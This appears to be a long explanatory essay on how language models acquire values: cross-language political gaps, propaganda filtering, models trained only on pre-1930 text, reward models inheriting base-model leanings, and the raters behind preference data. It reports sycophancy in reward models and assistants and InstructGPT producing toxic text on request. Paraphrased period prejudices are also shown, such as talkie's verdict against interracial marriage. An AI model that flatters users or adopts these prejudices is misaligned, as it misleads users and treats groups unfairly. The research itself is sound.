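Llama's answers about autocracy look more like a change of belief than of values. After training on the scripts, the model called China a democracy rather than defending autocracy, so its standard for good government may not have changed. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found a similar difference in beliefs when it tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media and pro-China social media users. The chatbots were more likely to repeat the claims in Mandarin than in English.

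The war in Ukraine raises moral questions more directly. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements, in 112 languages. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. Out of a possible 100 points, the lean was 70 in Ukrainian, 45 in Russian and 27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Some statements concern facts, such as what motivated the invasion, and others concern whether Russia was justified in using force. The overall score combines them, so it can't show whether the models' account of the war or their view of when war is justified differed between languages. Chupilkin suggests propaganda in the training data as a possible cause but did not trace it.

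Researchers could separate beliefs from values by asking a model, in Chinese and in English, whether an invented government may jail journalists who criticise it. If its answers were more tolerant in Chinese, the model would have learned a different standard. If they were more tolerant only when the country was China, it would have learned a belief about China or a partiality towards it. The existing results fit belief or partiality better than a different standard, since the models' answers about Britain and the United States were no more favourable in Chinese. The more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea could reflect a general tolerance of authoritarian rule, or friendly coverage of China's partners in the Chinese press.

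A mistaken belief can still mislead a system that learns values from people. If such a system inferred what Chinese citizens want from what they publish, it would find few complaints about censorship and could conclude that they don't mind it.

### Filtering propaganda out

Waight and colleagues point out that the simplest fix, translating every question into English before the model answers it, would hide the gap between languages but leave the influence in place.

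Some developers remove propaganda before training instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded websites that regulators, such as Latvia's media council, have restricted for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde used a statistical method to sort the Russian pages into 200 topics by the words they contained, and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

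Filtering by topic can catch propaganda that has spread to ordinary websites, which a blocklist would miss. But it also deletes what Russian opponents of the war, independent historians and gay writers have published on the same topics, because it ignores point of view. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, none of which would show whether its political answers had changed.

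## Models trained only on text from before 1930

Commercial models train on text from many countries and decades, so it is hard to tell which texts a given moral judgment came from. Training a model from scratch on writing from a single period is a more direct way to test this. If no later text gets into the training data, the model's moral judgments can only come from what people of that period wrote.

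Telling a modern model to imitate the past does not work as well. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), the literary scholar Underwood and his colleagues Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, told it the date and had it continue them. A program trained to date prose mostly placed its continuations around the twenty-first century, but placed the output of a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 in the right period.

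### How talkie learned to converse

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, one of the largest historical models. The model has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court rulings published up to the end of 1930, the latest year for which US copyright had expired.

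The developers used a program to detect and remove later text, but it missed some. Old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. As a result, talkie's answers can include Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

Training talkie to hold conversations exposed it to more modern influence. Ordinary training conversations would have taught it modern opinions and manners, so the developers began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used direct preference optimization, with a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging how well talkie followed instructions. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback made talkie's behaviour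 less true to the period, and a smaller version answered in listicles after the process.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern influence out of this stage too. Their English model, introduced in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. In its conversational training, the answers could use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the", but Claude still wrote some of the questions.

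Two smaller projects cover other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained Polish models of up to 349 million parameters on 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a model of 983 million parameters on 12,262 classical Chinese books. The available collections of such books give no dates, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. After Liu re-dated the collection, at least four books from after 1840 remained, and the model's coverage of events began to decline around 1820.

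The published tests of the 1913 model and Lüshi-1840 measure language skills and how well each model's knowledge stops at its cut-off date. The evidence on moral questions comes from talkie and the Polish models.

### Twelve contested questions

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5. It turned twelve questions from Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, into unfinished sentences that the models had to complete with a verdict and a reason.

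Half of the questions concerned sex and family life: contraception, abortion, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, interracial marriage and the spanking of children. The others concerned the death penalty, euthanasia, police permits for guns, wives who take paid jobs, women in high political office and openly gay teachers. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Yakura and colleagues do not list GPT-5.5's individual verdicts, but they print three of talkie's, which are paraphrased here.

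| Subject | talkie's verdict | talkie's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty for murder | Justifiable | No punishment is too severe for so dreadful a crime |
| Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves | Justifiable | It stops the child from doing worse |
| Marriage between a man and woman of different races | Unsuccessful | Racial differences work against harmony in marriage |

The figure of ten out of twelve probably exaggerates how far the two models differ on morality in general. The researchers wanted contested topics. Four of the twelve questions came from the General Social Survey, and the researchers ranked the candidates from that survey partly by how much public opinion had shifted. They also restricted GPT-5.5 to two possible verdicts, because 94 of its first 300 answers commented on the question without taking a position.

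The researchers sampled 25 completions per question and picked one by hand to print, normally one that gave the more common answer. The completions on euthanasia and the physical discipline of children fell on both sides, but the printed verdict "justifiable" doesn't show that split.

It is also unclear how much Claude's feedback affected the verdicts. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, which would rule out any effect, but another describes the talkie system used in the experiment as instruction-tuned.

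The two models differ in much more than the age of their training text. GPT-5.5 is a far more capable commercial system with its own later training. Levine and colleagues have released a better comparison, a "modern twin" that has talkie's design and computing budget but was trained on the web dataset FineWeb. Yakura and colleagues suggest using it in future work. Asking both base models the twelve questions would show much more clearly what the old text contributed.

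### Prejudice in the Polish models

Kocur first gave the Polish models a phrase that invites prejudice, the period newspaper heading "The Jewish question in Galicia". The 107-million-parameter model continued with an antisemitic stereotype, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote what looked like a population report with invented numbers. The text gave 700,000 foreign Jews in Galicia and, a few lines later, only 82,000 Jews in the whole province.

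The largest model continued a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", with news of a birth, an exhibition and a millers' rally. The two samples show that the models learned to produce antisemitic writing, but they don't show how often the models do so when the prompt doesn't call for it.

To estimate that, Kocur ran the largest model on openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. A word list flagged such a group in 320 of the 2,577 continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of the flagged continuations in random order, against a written definition of prejudice, and judged 3 of them prejudiced. If that rate held for all 320, about 1.2% of the continuations would be prejudiced. But the estimate rests on three cases and one reader, and the upper end of its 95% interval is seven times the lower end.

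Five modern models classified 301 continuations that an earlier version of the word list had flagged. The share each model classified as prejudiced ranged from 6% to 40%. When researchers use a modern model to detect faults in one trained on old text, the result therefore depends heavily on which modern model they pick.

A low rate on neutral prompts is also weak evidence of how strong a prejudice is, because most newspaper items about exhibitions and births give no reason to express one. A system that had learned contempt for a group could write thousands of harmless notices and still give unfair advice about a member of that group.

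Kocur opposes removing the prejudice from the models because historians need them to reflect their sources. Kocur recommends adding a filter and a clear explanation to any version the public can use. These limit the harm, but the underlying model keeps the prejudice it learned.

### Whose 1930?

None of this establishes what people believed at the time. Printed text over-represents people who could write, publish and have their work preserved, much as GPT-3's reference set over-represented some groups of writers. Libraries then choose what to scan. Four fifths of the Polish text comes from the digital collection of one library, the Jagiellonian in Kraków. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who build historical models, relays the argument that such models condense what archives happened to keep and can never be neutral reconstructions.

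The skew shows up when people ask talkie about itself. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and home. The speakers described in the answers were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and tended to have occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. When Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. So talkie's answer about married women's work may reflect Victorian books more than opinion in 1930.

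Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls on the eight Gallup questions. Talkie's verdicts matched the majority's on five. Coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time, so this is weak support. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, and opinion could have changed after talkie's training text ended.

People who talk to such a model may draw the stronger conclusion anyway. In the same study, 121 participants talked with talkie and tried to predict its verdicts. Their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among 119 participants who did this with GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

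A single verdict on a period also hides the disagreements within it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. Many of the questions are tied to a particular kind of writer. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial government report of 1882 gave him much of the credit, whereas the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, gave much of it to Indians themselves.

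On questions that ask for a short passage from a specified point of view, the base version of talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 25% of the time, compared with 14% for its modern twin, which has the same design and computing budget. Training on old text therefore helps, but talkie still rated a decoy as more likely in three-quarters of cases, so it is a poor guide to what people with different points of view believed.

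Including people missing from published text would help with this part of the problem. Breen suggests training conversational models on sources such as court testimony, which records the speech of accused criminals and witnesses. But if most of those people shared the published authors' prejudices, the model would still learn them.

### A value learner built in 1930

If engineers in 1930 had had today's methods and built a value learner from everything then in print, it might well have advised two people of different races not to marry, as talkie's answer suggests. The people rating its answers would have grown up with the same books and newspapers, and most would probably have approved.

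The usual checks would not have exposed the fault. Any additional text would have come from the same society. Tests on writing the system had not seen would have shown that it predicted people's judgments well, and every measure available to its designers would have indicated that it had learned human values accurately.

Participants in the Time Machine study pointed out to talkie that it endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted this in its judgments about particular groups. Many writers before 1930 had made similar complaints, but no text from 1930 could show the engineers which dissenters later generations would agree with. Some reformers were campaigning for racial equality, and others were campaigning to keep national prohibition of alcohol in the United States, which had begun in 1920. Prohibition ended in 1933, but a learner that extended the trends of the previous decades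 could easily have expected it to last.

Today's learners are in the same position, since they have no text from the next century. They can learn from history that people sometimes abandon moral views almost everyone once held, but a learner in 1930 could have learned the same from the abolition of slavery. Neither could predict from this which view people would abandon next. One participant who had talked to talkie wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

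Later opinion is not automatically better, however. The ten disagreements between talkie and GPT-5.5 do not establish which model is wrong, and some participants thought GPT-5.5 had a liberal bias of its own. Age alone is not a reason to call talkie's verdict on interracial marriage a distortion, but the verdict also rests on a factual claim, that such marriages fail, which people in 1930 could have investigated. Where the law or the neighbours punished such couples, though, the prejudice itself would have caused some of the failures.

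The judgment that murderers deserve to die depends less on facts, so evidence might not have changed it. Whether people in 1930 would have given up such views after longer reflection is a question about idealization.

The engineers could also have retrained their system every few years. It would then have picked up each change in moral opinion, but only after enough people had changed their minds and written about it. Until then, it would have kept advising couples against marriages that might have changed people's minds by succeeding.

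## Reward models that keep the values of the model they were built on

An engineer who disliked talkie's answer about interracial marriage could try to change it without waiting for society to write new books. She could pay people today to compare talkie's answers, train a reward model on their choices, and use it to retrain talkie. Whether that would work depends on how far the raters' choices replace what the model learned from its training text.

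One obstacle is the reward model itself, because developers build it from an existing language model, which can already make sense of a long answer. They adapt that model to output a single score instead of the next word, then train it on the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores still depend on the original language model. They mainly compared reward models built on two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

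### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can test every possible answer if the answers are short enough. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scoring every token in the vocabulary as an answer. One reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. The same developer trained another reward model on the same comparisons but built it on Llama, and that model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, the choice of underlying model accounted for 27% of the variation in how they ranked the tokens.

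The 2026 study summarized these long rankings using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "success", "skills" and "freedom". Another covers communion, relationships with other people, with words like "love", "friends" and "family". The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question and recorded the median rank of the words in each list. Half of the versions asked for the worst thing instead of the best. This was a useful check, since a reward model that scored "love" highly just because the word is common would do so for both kinds of question.

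The researchers tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes, measured as differences between average ranks, were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

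The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring answers. On average, the top ten answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones, since their top answers still included more communion words than agency words.

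A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which suggests that the scores partly reflect a model's tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

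The public models differ in size as well as family. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the underlying models

Christian and colleagues next tested the language models on their own. They recorded the probability that small instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama gave to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The pattern was the same as in the reward models. It also appeared in the base models, so it was present before either company tuned its model to follow instructions.

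They then compared the two families across the whole vocabulary, by turning round the formula that gives a trained model's probabilities from its starting probabilities and a reward. Given two models, the formula yields the reward that would turn the first into the second:

reward of an answer = β × log(probability in second model / probability in first model) + constant

The second model does not have to be trained from the first. The researchers treated Llama as if someone had trained it from Gemma, and worked out which answers that imaginary training must have rewarded. The table shows the calculation with invented probabilities, a β of 1 and a constant of 0.

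| Answer | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 2% | 40% | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| "Love" | 60% | 20% | −1.1 | −0.44 |
| A stray symbol | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 6.9 | 0.000003 |

The stray symbol has the highest reward, although neither model would ever give it as an answer. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the weighted score in the last column. They tested this score on a copy of Gemma they had trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they asked questions in the training format, all ten words ranked highest.

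In the real comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them. The gap usually grew with model size, so using larger models is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. All 21 comparisons used only the question about the greatest thing ever.

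### The same comparisons, different starting models

Public reward models differ in their training as well as in the models they were built on, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both the same way on the same comparisons, using the standard Bradley-Terry rule. One set of runs used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. Another used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

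In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps. Llama's scores rose for words like "families" and "marriages" and fell for "decision". Gemma's rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The rankings of agency and communion words then settled, but the gap remained.

The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons or more. That was not enough for a third model family, Alibaba's Qwen. Its reward model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and its distance from Llama did not shrink at all in the Skywork runs. The researchers also found a large gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method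 is designed to preserve some of the underlying model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

If two reward models trained on identical choices disagree, they cannot both match the raters, so at least one has preferences that did not come from the raters. Choosing better or fairer raters would not remove those preferences. A likely reason is that the comparisons don't cover many questions about values. Few raters have to choose between freedom and love, for example, and training adjusts the scores only as far as needed to fit the raters' choices. On questions the comparisons don't cover, the scores can stay close to the underlying model's values.

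The underlying model can then influence the finished assistant twice, as its starting point and through the reward model. Suppose a model is twice as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and a reward model built on it scores "Love" 0.5 higher than the raters' choices justify. With a β of 0.5, training raises the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. A developer could use a reward model from another family, but that may reduce performance. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training went better when the reward model and the assistant shared an underlying model.

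### Later tests and a partial challenge

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found similar persistence with a different measure in a study of white lies, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. Each model was told what a taster really thought of someone's cake and chose what the taster would tell the baker, from options such as "amazing" and "not amazing". From these choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two sets of comparisons with two training methods. In every combination, Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did. The comparisons shifted both models, mostly in the first quarter of training, but their overall profiles did not converge.

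In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied reasoning errors rather than values. One example is preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They took two base models and trained each separately on both models' instruction data. Across 32 such biases, the trained models grouped more by base model than by instruction data, but only loosely. Grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, on a scale where 1 would mean perfectly separate clusters.

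Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models, including two of equal size that the same developer had built by the same method, one on Llama and one on Qwen. On questions they could otherwise get right, the Llama-based model favoured a user's wrong answer 31% of the time and the Qwen-based model 24%. This difference is in flattery rather than agency or communion, but it again appeared between models trained the same way.

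The main challenge comes from research on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion throughout their training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The example answers changed the models' stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, one small Llama's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive when trained on a different dataset. Neither dataset's makers intended to teach opinions, and the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, so the Llama probably learned its neutrality from that model.

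Training on comparisons then changed these stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues traced this to the data. In two popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style, length or tone, so a model could learn almost nothing about values from them. The researchers also had another model write pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization on these pairs shifted the model being trained a long way towards a stance it already tended to take, but only part of the way towards one it rarely took. A method that uses a separate reward model barely shifted it, even with these pairs, unless the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

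In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much contrary data it takes to undo a political lean. They trained eleven copies of a Llama model on survey answers typical of US Democrats and Republicans, in different proportions, so that the copies ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. Further training on example answers brought every copy back to balance when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. Direct preference optimization on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. However, training on example answers made models lean further towards the majority side than the answers themselves did. The leans in this study also came from fine-tuning, and a lean from pretraining may be harder to remove. *The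 Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies which found that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove later than the reverse.

Preference training can also change a model's values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training and ranks 265 values by how strongly its answers express them. The ranking changed substantially during both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Safety-related values rose in the first stage and fell in the second, and the fall may have been unintended. Because the study follows a single base model, it cannot show whether a different one would have ended up with the same ranking.

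These results suggest that raters' comparisons often don't change a model's existing values, mainly because the comparisons rarely involve those values. Training on example answers that do involve them can change a model's stated opinions within a few thousand steps.

### From single words back to texts

A one-word answer is weak evidence of a value. "Love" is a stock reply to the question about the greatest thing in the world, so a model may have learned the cliché without learning to put relationships first. The 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers, but only up to about nine tokens. A stronger test would be to ask assistants trained with the two kinds of reward model for advice, such as whether to take a better job far from one's parents, and compare their answers.

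The controlled runs also started from instruction-tuned models. The base models show that the lean began in pretraining, but what remained after the comparisons may include values that Meta and Google added during instruction tuning.

Nobody has traced the lean to particular authors or texts. It would be a guess to say that Llama's training text included more writing by individualists, because Llama and Gemma also differ in their design and in how they split words into tokens. Itzhak and colleagues list the make-up of the text, its filtering and its division into tokens among the possible causes of the biases they studied, and say that the mechanism remains unclear. Talkie and its modern twin would allow a cleaner experiment because they differ mainly in their training text. If researchers built a reward model on each and trained both on the same present-day comparisons, any remaining gap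 on moral questions would most likely come from that difference in text.

Developers can try to correct a reward model's scores without knowing where a bias came from. Fein and colleagues reduced simple biases, such as a preference for long or short answers, by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the bias and deleting it. The method failed for flattery because reducing agreement with users' mistakes had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. They did not try it on agency and communion.

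Christian and colleagues advise developers to consider values as well as performance when they choose an open model to build on. For now, developers must choose between models that lean toward different values, without a measurement of which model is closest to what the raters themselves would say.

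## Paid raters: who they are, what they are told and what they reward

A reward model is supposed to reproduce raters' choices, but those choices are an imperfect record of which answers are good. They depend on who is hired, what raters are told in their guidelines to look for, and working conditions, which affect how carefully they look. Raters also have ordinary human weaknesses, such as liking to be agreed with.

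### The contractors behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about forty contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers and, for about 33,000 requests, ranked four to nine of the model's answers. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank each set.

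Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged text that was toxic, sexual, violent or political, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for people whose flags and rankings matched its own researchers' at least about 75% of the time. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

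Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and none was 65 or older.

Any two contractors agreed on which answer was better 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed with one another slightly more often (77%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly. In another test, reward models trained on four-fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and the other contractors' choices 70% of the time. So it mattered little which individuals OpenAI picked from this labour market. The tests don't show whether people who never do such work would have chosen the same answers.

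Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to a specific group of people, not to human values in general. The group includes the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. It also includes the customers whose requests OpenAI used, many of whom came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

### Rater pools in 2025 and 2026

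*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about their training data, found no further information from OpenAI about the raters for GPT-4 and later work. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. He calls a contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of ratings small, and says buyers expect to throw away much of the early work.

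The chip company Nvidia has been more open about a dataset it released for others to use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for English and programming, and the translation company Translated supplied those for other languages.

| Requests | Extra requirement for raters | Most common locations |
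|---|---|---|
| General | None | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Programming | Work as a software engineer | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Other languages | Fluency | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

Nvidia has too many raters for one person's quirks to matter much, whereas in *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier OpenAI project, 5 of 56 contractors supplied about half the data. But about three-quarters of Nvidia's general raters live in the US or the UK, so they may share biases common there.

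Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid end of this workforce, which includes professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs elsewhere, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They may be better than earlier crowdworkers at spotting a mistake in a proof, but their expertise doesn't make their moral or political views typical, and those views can also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sap and colleagues showing that raters' beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic.

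### What the guidelines ask for

OpenAI told its contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They were to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The finished model reflected the training priority, in most cases doing what the user asked even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

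The guidelines may also have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because their instructions told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so contractors tended to reward hedging and the reward model learned to do the same.

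Nvidia's guidelines are much more detailed. Raters had to judge overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and justify every choice in writing. For clarity, raters were told to generally prefer answers made more readable by paragraphs, lists or tables. If two answers seemed equally good, raters were to lean towards the shorter one. A reward model trained on these comparisons may therefore favour lists partly because Nvidia asked for them.

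Under the guidelines, raters also had to skip some requests, including those for medical, legal or financial advice and those involving illegal or unethical activities, stereotypes or self-harm. Nvidia had good reasons to avoid these subjects, but they involve many difficult moral choices, and on those choices a reward model is more likely to keep the values of the language model it was built on.

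The company that supplies the raters may also affect the results. Scale AI's raters usually called one answer clearly better, while Translated's raters more often rated the answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may train their raters differently, though the requests in other languages may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

### Pay, time and raters who use AI

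Nvidia does not say what its raters earned. Translated pays at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI sets pay according to the skills needed and the local cost of living. On 5 December 2026, the job board page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for all kinds of AI training work, not just rating. Its companion page, *The AI Training Rate Card*, shows that for a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. Workers may earn less than the advertised rates because they are not always paid for all their time.

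*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards among American data workers. The union has an interest in reporting bad conditions, and not every project has them. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 said the pay was fair and none disagreed. The WebGPT contractors earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per task, so they gained nothing by rushing, and took about ten minutes over each comparison.

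Time pressure could lead raters to favour answers that look good at a glance, since checking a fact takes longer than noticing a tidy layout. None of these sources measures how much pay or deadlines change the ratings.

Raters under pressure can also ask a chatbot to do the work. Nvidia banned its raters from using AI tools, and both suppliers took steps to enforce the ban. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that people training OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI. If many raters consult the same chatbot, its preferences are recorded as human ones and become a shared bias. Checking whether raters agree with one another would make the problem worse, because those who copied from the same chatbot would look especially reliable.

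### Do raters reward agreement?

The best-known human weakness in this work is that people like to be agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, found flattery in several commercial assistants, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary. It also examined existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, which was evidence that the assistants had learned some of their flattery from raters.

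In ordinary comparisons, however, an answer that agrees with the user may also be warmer, longer or more accurate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: agreement with the user, length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness.

To make a pair of answers that differed in length, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to be longer, and then rewrite the long version to be shorter. They compared the two rewrites because if they had used the original answer as the short version, only the long one would have been rewritten, and any side effects of rewriting would have looked like effects of length. For agreement, they used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques".

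Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the US and the UK, paid $15 an hour, judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those pairs concerned research on language technology. The result for vagueness is less reliable because the researchers knew what they were testing for.

Four public reward models, two built on Llama and two on Gemma, scored the same pairs. All four had been trained on Skywork, the dataset Christian and colleagues used to compare the two model families. The table shows how often each side chose the answer with more of the feature.

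| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 90% | About the same |
| Length | 60% | 34% |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Vagueness | 61% | Much less often |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each feature and the choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five features, it was +0.36 for the reward models, which clearly favoured the features, and −0.12 for people, who mildly disliked them. The reward models went against the human majority on 39% of the pairs.

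People therefore did not generally prefer longer answers. When the extra words added nothing, they chose the shorter answer about two-thirds of the time. Raters who seem to reward length may often be rewarding the information that longer answers tend to contain. The study did not test confident tone, which people might also be expected to reward, but OpenAI's experience with hedging suggests that guidelines can lead raters to favor less confident answers.

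The result for agreement is harder to reconcile with the 2023 study, since the crowdworkers chose the agreeable answer only about half the time. This may be because they were reading a stranger's opinion and had nothing of their own to defend. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether someone other than the person who wrote the request should rate the answer, to avoid flattery. In the early Anthropic project that Lambert describes, the same worker held the conversation and chose between the answers. Ordinary users who vote on a chatbot's replies are always rating answers to their own requests.

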